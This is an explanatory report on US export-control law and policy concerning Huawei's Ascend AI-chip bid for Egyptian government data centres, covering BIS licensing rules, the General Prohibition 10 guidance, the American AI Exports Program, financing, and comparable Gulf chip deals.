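American officials disagreed in 2025 about how seriously to take Huawei's small offers. Some wanted to approve American chip sales to the Gulf quickly, before Huawei won customers there and increased its shipments, according to Advisor Perspectives. Others thought a company offering only a few thousand second-rate chips posed no urgent threat, so the United States could take its time and demand strict security conditions. Huawei's offer to Egypt was also small, at a couple of thousand chips, but most or all of them were its best.

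## What does US law say about Huawei and Nvidia chips in Egypt?

American companies need a licence from the US Commerce Department to sell Egypt advanced AI chips, and the policy the department set in 2023 favours granting one. The department presumes that Chinese companies broke US export controls in designing or making Huawei's Ascend chips, and in May 2025 it warned that anyone who buys, finances or uses those chips, in any country, risks a penalty. The US would find it hard to penalise an Egyptian ministry, but easier to penalise the banks and contractors the ministry would need.

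Both policies rest on the Export Administration Regulations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces.

### The licence for American chips

BIS first restricted advanced AI chips in October 2022, to keep them from the Chinese military. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the licence requirement to many other countries, using country groups that BIS already had for other purposes. The rule took effect on 17 November 2023. Group D:1 contains countries of national-security concern, D:4 contains countries of missile-technology concern, and D:5 contains countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Exporting the chips to a country in any of these groups requires a licence unless the country also belongs to A:5 or A:6, the groups for closer partners.

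Egypt needs a licence for the chips because the US lists it as a missile-technology concern. BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* (2011) marks Egypt for missile technology and for chemical and biological weapons, but not for national security. The August 2026 version still gives it two marks and does not include it in Group A. Egypt's listing therefore predates the AI chips in question and is unrelated to how it uses AI. *Not Letting the Chips Fall Where They May*, a guide to the 2023 changes by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, names Egypt alongside Bahrain, Jordan and Kuwait.

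The Next Web says about 40 countries are in Egypt's position. Group D lists 47 destinations, or 45 without Israel and Taiwan, which are exempt as partners. Roughly half of those 45 are under an arms embargo and are treated much more strictly than Egypt.

The exporter normally applies for the licence, and has to tell BIS who will receive the chips and what for. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), BIS presumes that it will refuse applications for embargoed countries and approve those for other countries, so officials would need a reason to turn down a sale to Egypt. The presumption of approval doesn't apply if the buyer or its parent company has its headquarters in an embargoed country. Huawei is based in China, so it would have little chance of getting Nvidia chips for its own cloud region in Cairo. After exporters asked whether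 they still needed a licence to supply Chinese-owned companies outside China, BIS confirmed that they did in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

One obvious reason to refuse a sale to Egypt would be the risk of the chips ending up with a Chinese company, and military use could be another. The licence requirement is one of a set of controls meant to preserve "regional stability". The general test for these controls, in eCFR's *§ 742.6 Regional stability*, is whether an export could upset a region's military balance. BIS has more specific rules for AI chips, but officials would probably still consider the military balance if the Egyptian armed forces were to share the machines, as Huawei has proposed.

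BIS can also approve a sale with conditions. Its January 2026 rule on chips for China, published in the Federal Register, requires the Chinese recipient to screen its customers and block remote access by unauthorised users. The rule also limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what the seller ships to American customers. A volume limit would make little sense for an order as small as Egypt's, but BIS could easily copy the screening and access conditions. It has attached security conditions to sales in the Gulf.

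### The worldwide rule and what replaced it

In January 2025, during President Biden's last week in office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to any country. Close allies could expect approval. Egypt and most other countries would each have had an allowance for 2025 to 2027, and BIS would have refused sales beyond it.

BIS set the allowance at 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Huawei's 950DT performs about 486 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

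486 × 16 ≈ 7,800 TPP

The 2,008 chips in Huawei's offer would total about 15.6 million TPP if all were 950DTs. The allowance would have let Egypt import about 50 times as much American computing power, so the rule would have constrained Egypt's hoped-for exports of AI computing long before it affected the government's own data centres.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write another. Allies and American AI companies had complained that the rule would weaken US competitiveness, according to the law firm Wiley's account of the announcement, *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*.

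The announcement left the text of the regulations unchanged. BIS had merged its older licence requirement for the most powerful chips into the new worldwide one, so lawyers had to work out which parts of the same paragraph still applied. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether the announcement counted as a rule, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Egypt's position was clearer than most because BIS had suspended only the new requirements, which implied that the 2023 licence was still necessary. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that it was.

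The promised replacement was slow to arrive. A draft called "AI Action Plan Implementation" reached the White House for review in February 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News (2026), a blog that follows federal rule-making. It disappeared from the government's tracking system the next month. 3DTested's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, which relies on a Reuters report, describes a plan for several tiers of licensing, depending on how much computing power the buyer intended to install. The tier for modest shipments covered up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. An American order with the same arithmetic speed as Huawei's would have fallen within that tier, since it would have needed fewer than 400.

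BIS finally repealed the Biden rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that this restores the earlier licence requirement for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which include Egypt. BIS's summary of the rule announces no tougher test for Egypt's group, so the 2023 presumption of approval is the best guide to how BIS would treat an application now, though it would be worth having a lawyer confirm this before relying on it.

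The same rule closed a gap that had let Chinese companies rent Nvidia's best chips in other countries when they couldn't import them. The gap existed because BIS had advised in 2009 that renting out computing power over a network was not an export, as Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Exporters now need a licence if they know a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP, the power of at most about 300 Nvidia B300 chips, to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. BIS adds together data centres that work as one system, and a centre's operator may need a licence if it takes on such customers later. Recommendation software used by retailers and social networks is exempt.

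This change should hardly affect data centres that only Egyptian ministries use, but it matters more for the ministers' plan to make Egypt a hub that sells computing abroad. An operator with Nvidia chips would have to find out who ultimately owned its larger customers, and would need American permission to rent a big cluster to a Chinese technology company. BIS (2026) described the change as aligning the rules for remote use with those for physical shipments.

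The rule also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries to which chip exports need a licence, bringing the total to about 50. BIS thought chips sent to those five were too likely to be diverted. American companies can still send chips to their own data centres there without a licence if they file reports, but BIS describes no such exemption for Egypt. Microsoft might therefore find it easier to equip a data centre in Malaysia than in Cairo, despite officials' worries about diversion from Malaysia.

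### Why BIS thinks Ascend chips are illegal

On 13 May 2025, the day it dropped the Biden rule, BIS warned about Chinese AI chips. BIS first said in a press release that using Huawei's Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls, but soon replaced that sentence with a milder one about alerting industry to the risks. BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) is closer to the milder version. It describes a high probability of past violations and a risk to users, but doesn't declare every use illegal.

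The argument runs as follows.

1. US export controls cover some goods that foreign companies make outside the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip can fall under American jurisdiction if its designers used certain American software or technology, or if its manufacturer used equipment derived from such technology.
2. BIS considers it likely that every advanced AI chip from a Chinese designer meets that description, whichever country the factory is in.
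3. The companies involved therefore probably needed US licences while making the chip. They would have needed one to send the design files to the factory and another to send the finished chips back to the designer. The involvement of certain companies on the Entity List, such as Huawei, could also require one.
4. Unless BIS granted those licences, somebody probably broke the law in producing the chip.
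5. General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to deal in an item covered by US export controls while knowing that a violation has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with it. The forbidden acts include buying, selling, financing, transporting, storing, using and servicing the item.
6. "Knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability. By publishing the warning, BIS made it much harder for a buyer to plead ignorance.

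The last step gave the guidance its force. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* (2025) calls it the first presumption of its kind. The government ordinarily has to show what a particular buyer knew about a particular shipment, but here BIS announced in advance what it thinks every buyer of these chips should suspect. Peter Lichtenbaum, a lawyer at Covington & Burling, likewise reads the guidance as a notice to companies in the United States and abroad (*Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use*, 2025).

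A buyer can try to rebut the presumption. BIS advises anyone considering the chips to confirm with the supplier that the US authorised both the transfer of the production technology and the return of the finished chips. Egypt could ask Huawei for that evidence, but Huawei seems unlikely to provide it.

The argument is weakest at the second step, because BIS gives no evidence about how any individual Ascend model was designed or made, and uses the word "likely" throughout. Its case would be strong for chips that contain Huawei's stockpiled dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which uses a lot of American technology. It would weaken if Huawei designed a chip using only Chinese software and had it made using only Chinese machines. That seems some way off, because Huawei's main manufacturer, SMIC, still depends on foreign equipment.

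If BIS is right about the second step, Huawei would also seem to need a US licence to ship the chips from China to Egypt, because the 2023 requirement covers foreign-made chips that fall under US jurisdiction. If Huawei shipped them without one, the buyer would be dealing in goods involved in a new violation as well as the suspected earlier ones. The BIS guidance concentrates on what happened before the chip reached the seller and doesn't discuss this situation.

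The repeal of the Biden rule left these controls intact. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept the foreign direct product rule's worldwide reach for advanced chips.

### Is the 950 series covered?

In the guidance, BIS names Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D chips. It doesn't name the 950 series, which Huawei announced four months later. But BIS calls its list illustrative and applies the presumption to any Chinese-designed chip powerful enough to fall under 3A090, its main category for AI chips.

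A chip falls into that category if its TPP is at least 4,800. Slower chips can also qualify if their performance is high relative to their area. The 910B has a TPP of about 5,100 and the 950DT about 7,800, so the 950DT is covered unless its real speed is far below Huawei's published figure. The same is true of the 950PR, which does arithmetic at the same speed.

Whether Egypt uses Huawei's 950s or 910Bs for its inference clusters makes little legal difference, though an Egyptian bank's lawyers might be more nervous about the 910B because BIS has listed it by name.

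BIS made one exception that Egypt might use, promising not to take action against anyone who obtains a chip solely to analyse or evaluate its technical capabilities. The exception refers to an "individual" chip and gives destructive testing as an example. It would probably cover Egyptian engineers examining a single 950DT, but they could not rely on it to borrow a 64-chip cabinet and run the national language model for a month.

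### Who in Egypt could be liable?

General Prohibition 10 applies to the goods wherever they are, so even foreigners outside the United States can breach it. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* concludes that the guidance amounts to a ban on using, selling, transferring, financing or servicing the named chips, for both Americans and foreigners. The firm adds that the licence exceptions BIS offers for other advanced chips don't exempt a buyer from this prohibition, which requires a separate waiver.

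The Egyptian ministry that signed the contract would be ordering and buying the chips, and a state company that ran the data centres would be storing and using them. A bank that lent money for the purchase or guaranteed the payment would be financing them. An Egyptian contractor that delivered, installed or repaired the servers would be transporting or servicing them. BIS might regard each of these activities as a separate violation. Civil servants who typed questions into an assistant running on the chips would technically be using them too, but they seem very unlikely to be prosecuted.

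BIS lists imprisonment, fines and the loss of export privileges as possible penalties. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the regulations, allows up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million for each wilful violation. Civil fines can reach twice the value of the transaction. A company that lost its export privileges could no longer receive American-controlled goods, which include a lot of the ordinary servers, network equipment and software that data-centre operators use.

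The United States would find it very hard to enforce any of this against the Egyptian government. American courts generally can't try a foreign ministry for running its own affairs, and Egypt will not extradite its officials for carrying out a government contract. State-owned companies have less protection. In a 2023 case about Halkbank, a Turkish state bank accused of helping Iran evade sanctions, the US Supreme Court held that the main American statute on foreign states' immunity does not cover criminal prosecutions. It left the bank's other arguments for immunity to a lower court.

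Private companies are easier targets for the US because an Egyptian bank needs American banks to make dollar payments, and a contractor may sell American equipment to its other customers. Either might refuse to work on Huawei's project well before BIS opened a case. Paying Huawei in yuan would keep American banks out of the transaction, but the Egyptian bank would still be financing the chips and could still lose its dollar business.

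BIS has used General Prohibition 10 to pressure foreign companies before. In March 2022 it published a list of about 100 aircraft that had flown to Russia in apparent breach of US controls, and warned that anyone who refuelled or repaired them might also be breaking the law. That gave airports and maintenance firms in other countries a reason to turn the planes away. The tactic would probably work less well on Ascend chips, because an aircraft has to land and be serviced somewhere, while a chip could sit in an Egyptian government building for years with only Huawei's own engineers handling it.

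The clearest known effect of the Ascend warning was in Malaysia, where the government disowned a planned Huawei system within days, without any penalty. Neither The Next Web nor Alhurra mentions BIS punishing anyone for using an Ascend chip. Chinese companies use them in very large numbers, and BIS could hardly pursue them all. A foreign government's purchase would be more conspicuous, and American officials might want to punish it to deter others. They might equally decide that a public fight with Egypt over 2,008 chips would do more damage than the chips themselves.

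The US government has simpler ways to respond, which don't require a court to accept BIS's theory about how Huawei's chips were made. It could license Nvidia chips in Egypt on condition that no Ascend chips share the site. It could also delay or refuse the licences, although it would have to overcome its own presumption of approval. It could put the Egyptian operator on the Entity List. In the November 2026 rule, BIS also threatened countries that tolerate evasion of its new controls with import restrictions and a lower standing in the export-control system. Buying Ascend chips is not evasion of those controls, but the threat shows that BIS is now willing to penalise countries as well as companies.

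Mohamed Azzam warned in his Alhurra interview that tighter American restrictions could interrupt deliveries of chips or software updates even after Egypt had paid for the centre and it was running. With a Huawei system, the most likely cause of an interruption would be a shortage of parts, since Huawei writes its own software. With an American system, BIS could impose new licence requirements on replacement chips, so Egypt would face a political risk with either supplier.

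### China's counter-threat

In May 2025, China's commerce ministry threatened legal action over the guidance, relying on the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021. The law forbids organisations and individuals to implement or assist foreign measures that discriminate against Chinese companies, and a company harmed by a violation can sue in a Chinese court.

An Egyptian bank could therefore face legal risk in both the US and China. Financing Huawei's chips might breach US rules, but if the bank refused and cited the BIS guidance, Huawei could sue it in China. A judgment there would matter if the bank had Chinese assets or business partners. A prudent bank that wanted to refuse would cite credit risk and not mention the US rules. The ministry is less exposed because the Chinese law doesn't oblige a government to choose Huawei in a tender, and it could reject the offer over price, performance or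 security.

It is not known whether American officials have raised the warning about Ascend chips with the Egyptian government, according to The Next Web. They may not need to, because the guidance is public and lawyers for a bank or contractor with American business would probably find it when they reviewed the deal.

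## How did Washington try to counter the bid?

The State Department tried to assemble a group of American companies to bid against Huawei. As of early December 2026, no company had publicly confirmed joining, and there was no public record of an American offer in the Egyptian tender. A US government programme promotes packages of American AI technology abroad, but as of August it had not approved any, so American diplomats had no package ready to show Egypt.

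### The approach to American companies

Al-Eqtisadiah names Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft among the companies the State Department contacted, so there may have been others. The department needed several because none of the three normally sells everything Huawei offered. Nvidia and AMD design accelerators and compete with each other. Microsoft rents out computing, but usually from data centres it runs itself. Someone would also have had to build the servers and find staff in Egypt, whereas Huawei could do most of the project alone.

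The companies had little commercial reason to hurry. Enough Nvidia chips to match the arithmetic speed of Huawei's would cost only about $16 million, while Nvidia's revenue in the three months to October 2025 was about $57 billion, or $26 million an hour. A company might still have joined to please the administration or in the hope of larger orders later.

In public, the State Department said only that Egypt was one of dozens of countries it was talking to about American AI. Its spokesperson added that the United States would work with them in ways that "respect sovereignty and expand capabilities". This wording would appeal to a government that wants to keep its data at home, but it doesn't commit the United States to anything. The department also pointed to the export programme, according to The Next Web, and would not say whether federal money was available for Egypt.

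The latest public mention of an American proposal came on 13 September, when Lee referred to a rival offer without explaining it. MEA Tech Watch's undated summary of the Bloomberg report says that nobody had confirmed an American proposal. The American developers who met Egypt's communications minister that September were pursuing a separate private project.

This silence is hard to interpret. The companies may have declined, or the department may have lost interest. An American offer could also have reached Cairo without being reported, since bids in a government tender are normally confidential. Outsiders know about Huawei's bid only because Bloomberg obtained the documents.

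### What the export programme sells

President Trump ordered the creation of the American AI Exports Program in July 2025, in Executive Order 14320. The International Trade Administration, the part of the Commerce Department that promotes American exports, runs it. By November 2026 the department had renamed it the American SI Exports Program, because the administration now calls AI "Super Intelligence".

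The programme promotes "full-stack" packages, in which a group of companies offers everything a buyer needs to use AI. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) requires each package to have five layers: hardware (including chips, servers and cloud services), systems for preparing data, AI models, security, and applications for particular fields, such as healthcare or defence. A buyer does not have to take every layer, so Egypt could buy chips and servers and run its own Arabic model on them.

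One American company, the "anchor member", applies on behalf of the whole consortium. The largest supplier in each layer must also be a member. In the application, the consortium names at least one target country or region and describes the foreign competition there, but doesn't have to identify a buyer. It also explains who would build, own and operate the system, and what help it wants from the government. Companies from China and other "countries of concern" can't take part, even as subcontractors or local partners.

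The rule on American content could complicate a US bid in Egypt. Officials presume that a package has enough American content if at least 51% of its hardware's value comes from US manufacturing. Nvidia's accelerators are made mostly in Taiwan, so a package built around them might miss that threshold, although officials can still approve it.

The other rule is that the AI model's owner must normally be at least 51% American. Egypt already has its own model, Karnak, and would presumably want it at the centre of a national system. In exceptional cases the department can let a foreign company supply the model for a package in its own country. An Egyptian company offering a version of Karnak might qualify, but the consortium would have to show that including it served the American national interest.

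The Commerce Department decides on each application after consulting the departments of State, War and Energy and the White House science office. It doesn't rank applications, but approves every package it considers in the national interest. The International Trade Administration told applicants that their case would generally be stronger if American involvement could sway a buyer choosing between American technology and rival technology from a country of concern. Egypt's tender fits that description very closely.

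Approval, which the department calls designation, puts a package on a "menu" that American officials show to foreign governments. The consortium may also get introductions to foreign officials, faster review of its export licences, and referrals to federal lenders, but it is not guaranteed a licence, a loan or a customer. The department can promote several packages to the same buyer, or support a company outside the programme.

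In Egypt, the faster licence review might help most, because any American bidder would need a licence for its chips. An offer that depended on a pending licence would look risky beside Huawei's promise to finish in 12 months.

### From no deals to 33 packages

The programme had produced no deals when Bloomberg reported Huawei's bid, more than a year after the executive order. This was partly because the Commerce Department accepted applications from 1 April to 30 June 2026 and was still reviewing them in August. Companies also could not yet apply for help with a specific deal, such as the Egyptian tender.

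The Commerce Department received 78 applications to the US AI export program, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). David Fogel, a department official, said this was three times as many as the department had expected, the news agency IANS reported in *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). Officials also warned that the Commerce and State departments had too few staff for their growing work in commercial diplomacy.

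The shortage of staff may explain why the first designations came late. The International Trade Administration had planned to check each application within 14 business days and decide within another 60 calendar days. On that schedule, even complete applications that arrived on the last day would have had an answer by about 19 September. The department announced its first designations on 16 November, about eight weeks later.

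Washington approved 33 packages, according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026). Nineteen companies lead them, including Microsoft (*Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs*, Free Press Journal). Microsoft is one of the three companies the State Department is known to have contacted about Egypt, and it now leads a package that American diplomats can offer abroad. No public evidence connects that package to the Egyptian tender.

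The claim that the programme has produced no deals is therefore a little out of date, though nobody has announced a sale under it yet. Stan describes what the consortia may offer and how the government will help them, but names no foreign customer.

Larger chip deals have gone ahead outside the export programme. On 23 November the Commerce Department agreed to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028, two-thirds of them for data centres run by American companies. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) presents this as an agreement between the two governments and doesn't mention the programme. A rich government that wants hundreds of thousands of chips can evidently negotiate with Washington directly. The programme should matter more to a buyer like Egypt, whose order is too small to justify months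 of negotiation between governments.

A second kind of application opened on 30 November. Companies can now form an "on-demand" consortium for a single foreign deal, supplying only the layers it requires, as the U.S. Department of Commerce explains in *AI Consortia*. An on-demand consortium would have suited the State Department's August effort much better than the standing packages. If Egypt's tender is still open, an American group could apply now, though the application would take time and Huawei has had its offer in since August.

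### What each side could lend

Huawei's price and payment terms are secret, and no American terms are public. Financing could still decide the contest, because a cheap loan can be worth as much as a large discount.

If Egypt borrowed $60 million for the data centres and repaid the principal in ten equal yearly instalments, it would pay $26.4 million in interest at 8%, but $9.9 million at 3%. The $16.5 million difference is more than a quarter of the loan, and about as much as the Nvidia chips for an equivalent training system might cost.

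The US government has two main lenders for such projects. The Export-Import Bank lends to foreign buyers of American goods, including governments, or guarantees commercial banks' loans to them. It can have up to $135 billion outstanding worldwide. The Development Finance Corporation invests in projects in poorer countries, lends to them and insures them against political risks. Congress raised its ceiling from $60 billion to $205 billion in December 2025. The corporation mostly supports private projects, so it would suit a company that rented computing to Egyptian ministries better than data centres the state bought.

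The Export-Import Bank normally follows an agreement among mostly rich countries, which China hasn't joined, that sets minimum interest rates and down payments for export loans. In 2019 Congress told the bank to compete with Chinese lending in certain industries, including AI, and set a goal of reserving a fifth of its financing ceiling, or $27 billion, for this. The bank's authorisation from that year expires on 31 December 2026, so a loan to Egypt in 2027 would depend on Congress renewing it.

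Chinese state banks have supported Huawei's customers for much longer. The China Development Bank agreed in 2004 to provide them with up to $10 billion, and raised the limit to $30 billion in 2009. *The Wall Street Journal* estimated in 2019 that Huawei had received as much as $75 billion in state support. About $46 billion of that came as loans, credit lines and other help from state lenders, and most of the rest was tax relief.

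Huawei rejected the newspaper's account. It said it had received only small research grants, which were also available to other companies, and that these made up less than 0.3% of its revenue over ten years. Even if accurate, this doesn't address the loans, which matter more to a buyer. But a credit line is a limit on lending, and customers may borrow much less. A loan at market rates isn't a subsidy, and European governments also support their telecoms companies' exports with credit.

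These totals are a poor guide to Egypt, because $60 million is a tiny fraction of any of them. Either government could finance the whole project. Huawei has the advantage of experience, having already helped Telecom Egypt get a loan with Chinese state backing. An American consortium would have to bring together several companies and a federal lender, which would apply its own credit rules even if the Commerce Department had approved the package. Those checks might be slow because Egypt already has a large foreign debt.

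### The argument over spreading American chips

The attempt to outbid Huawei reflects one side of a long dispute in Washington. David Sacks, who was advising President Trump on AI in 2025, argued that China was catching up quickly and that the country that built its network of partners fastest would win. Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein (2025), in *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips*, report a similar argument from several company executives, who urged the administration to loosen the Biden-era controls because they expected countries that couldn't buy American chips to turn to China.

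Nvidia and Microsoft both took this side publicly. In May 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called American chip controls on China a failure, arguing that they had spurred Chinese competitors. The same month Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told a Senate committee that the contest with China would depend on whose technology the rest of the world adopted. He cited Huawei's success in telecoms as a warning. Both companies profit from foreign sales and so have an interest in this argument, but the telecoms example is fair. The Next Web notes that Huawei became the largest maker of telecoms equipment partly by starting with small shipments to markets its rivals had neglected.

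In the Commerce Department's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026), William Kimmitt, who heads the International Trade Administration, tied American leadership in AI to the ability to export the technology to allies. Fogel called the competition with China a race the United States had to win.

The critics' best-known worry is diversion, in which chips sold to one country end up serving a Chinese company. In May 2025 the administration was considering letting the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 of the most advanced chips a year. According to Hawkins and colleagues, China hawks in Washington feared that Chinese companies would obtain the chips or use them remotely. Some Pentagon officials doubted that G42, the Emirati AI company that was to receive a fifth of the chips, would fully cut its ties with China. John Moolenaar, the senior Republican on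 the House committee on China, called for "scrutiny and verifiable guardrails".

Other officials worried that Gulf governments with questionable human-rights records might misuse powerful AI, and doubted that it should be sent to them. Another concern is that chips sold abroad are unavailable to American companies. Republican Senator Jim Banks proposed making chipmakers offer their products to American customers before selling to China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The Senate passed his proposal in October 2025 as part of a defence bill, but Congress left it out of the final version after Nvidia lobbied against it.

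By late 2026 the administration was both promoting exports and tightening controls. Three days after the Commerce Department announced the 33 packages, BIS restricted sales to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. This addressed much of the hawks' concern about remote use. The Qatar agreement, signed the following week, also sets conditions on physical and remote access and requires operators to check their customers' identities.

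These worries do not apply equally to Egypt. A few hundred chips would hardly affect supply. Diversion is possible, but inspectors could count the machines in an afternoon, and the government would have little reason to rent computing to Chinese companies. Misuse is the serious concern, because the government's tender drew an offer that included military uses and population-wide surveillance. The conditions the Commerce Department announced for Qatar restrict who can access the chips, but would not stop a government from using its own chips to watch its citizens. The International Trade Administration's criteria for approving packages cover the end user and end use as matters of national security, but don't mention human rights.

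Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, make a different criticism of the programme. They want the administration to use it as a tool of foreign policy and warn against merely approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. By that standard, Egypt is a better use of the programme than the Gulf, where American companies were already keen to sell. They had shown little interest in Egypt until Huawei made its offer, so government help might change the outcome there.

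## How have US and Chinese suppliers fared elsewhere in the Middle East and Africa?

American companies have won the large AI chip orders in the Gulf. Chinese companies have signed dozens of smaller technology deals there, many for surveillance and smart-city systems. In Kenya, Microsoft and an Emirati partner promised in 2024 to build a $1 billion data centre, but the project stalled over electricity and money.

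### American chips in the Gulf

The Gulf agreements date from President Trump's visit in May 2025. In Abu Dhabi, Trump and the president of the United Arab Emirates unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt AI data centre campus, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42, an AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, is building the campus with American partners. OpenAI will use the first phase, a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE.

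The department noted that nearly half the world's population lives within 3,200 kilometres of the UAE. Cairo is about 2,400 kilometres from Abu Dhabi, so the campus could compete for many of the foreign customers that Egypt's ministers hope to attract.

Humain, Saudi Arabia's equivalent of G42, belongs to the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. In November 2025 Humain announced a deal with Nvidia and Amazon to put 150,000 Nvidia chips in data centres in Riyadh, Fortune (2025) reported. Humain also agreed to build a 500-megawatt data centre for Elon Musk's company xAI.

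These plans far exceeded what the US government had allowed. On 19 November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). Each allocation has about 90 times the arithmetic speed of Huawei's whole offer to Egypt but would cover less than a quarter of Humain's plan with Amazon. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 secures Nvidia chips but says needs far more* (2025) reports that G42's share was enough for the first phase of its campus.

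Both companies have since received chips. Humain's first shipment arrived in late December 2025, according to Saudi Gazette's *HUMAIN receives first shipment of latest NVIDIA AI chips* (2025). The UAE's ambassador in Washington announced the first Emirati delivery on 8 May 2026. Neither announcement seems to have included the number of chips, so it is unclear how many of the 70,000 authorised chips had arrived by December 2026. Another Abu Dhabi company, Aleria, was deploying 16,000 Nvidia chips in August, according to CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI* (2026).

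The UAE waited almost a year between the agreement and the first chips, and Humain waited about seven months. An American order for Egypt could move faster because it would be far smaller. Still, the Gulf delays give Egyptian officials a reason to ask any American bidder who would bear the cost if a licence came late.

Stargate UAE was still under construction on 18 November 2026 and should reach its full gigawatt in early 2028, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*. Reuters put the capacity due in 2026 at 200 megawatts, while the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* gives 500 for the campus. Humain agreed in October to add 84 megawatts of Nvidia computing, including 50 for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

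War has complicated these projects. After the United States and Israel began bombing Iran in February 2026, Iran attacked Gulf states that host American forces. In March its attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Emirati planners will probably spread the later phases of the campus around the country and may put some of it underground, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned.

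Egypt is farther from Iran, which might appeal to a cloud company worried about the war. But the war has hurt Egypt too, by reducing traffic through the Suez Canal.

### What G42 and Humain gave up

The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in data centres in the United States in return for American chips, Reuters reports. G42 had already started changing suppliers. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the *Financial Times* in December 2023 that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it couldn't work with both sides. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 four months later. G42 has not publicly disclosed how much Huawei equipment it removed or whether any remains.

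Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, said in October 2025 that the company had given American officials detailed guarantees, including a promise not to buy Huawei equipment. "I will never do that," he told Bloomberg in an interview for *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025). The Commerce Department approved chip exports to Humain three weeks later.

Humain also agreed not to let anyone train Chinese frontier models on its computers, according to Semafor's *Chinese tech firms deepen ties in Saudi Arabia* (2026). The restriction applies to training, so Humain can still offer its customers finished Chinese models that are free to download. It has also commissioned an Arabic model from the Chinese developer MiniMax.

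The Commerce Department attached "rigorous security and reporting requirements" to both approvals, but its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* does not specify them. G42 says it will run the chips under a compliance system of its own that follows the department's guidelines. The 2025 campus agreement reserves the computing capacity for large American cloud companies and approved providers, and commits both governments to stricter checks on customers.

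It is less clear whether the US also expects Gulf governments to remove Huawei from their telecoms networks. Zhou (2026) writes in *China doubles down on Gulf tech as US forces AI chip choice* that Washington will supply its most advanced chips only if Gulf countries remove Chinese technology from their core networks. The Commerce Department's statement contains no such condition, though officials may have set it privately.

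Gulf governments have kept dealing with Huawei. In June 2026 Saudi Arabia signed urban-development deals with Chinese partners including Huawei and TikTok's owner, ByteDance (Chang, 2026, *Saudi Arabia signs construction, smart-city deals with Chinese firms*). That month Dubai's transport authority signed a memorandum with Huawei on AI and smart transport (MEED, 2026, *Dubai signs agreements in China for metro and AI*). Neither deal involves a core telecoms network, so Zhou could still be right. But the firm commitments on the public record bind the companies that receive the chips, and whole countries have not stopped buying from Huawei.

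This distinction would matter a lot to Egypt, where Huawei has supplied telecoms networks for more than two decades. The government could keep Huawei out of a few new AI data centres at little cost, but replacing Huawei's equipment across the national phone network would probably cost far more than the data centres.

### The UAE's new export status

In July 2026 BIS moved the UAE into a more favourable group of countries, but with a large exception for AI chips (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026).

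BIS removed the UAE from the groups of countries that concern it over missile technology and over chemical and biological weapons. It then added the UAE to A:5, whose members normally don't need the AI chip licence. For the UAE, BIS kept the licence requirement and listed the buyers that can ignore it:

- UAE government agencies, including the defence ministry and the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors
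- G42 and its cloud company, Core42
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, along with their subsidiaries

Other companies can ask to join the list, and the Commerce secretary has 30 days to decide.

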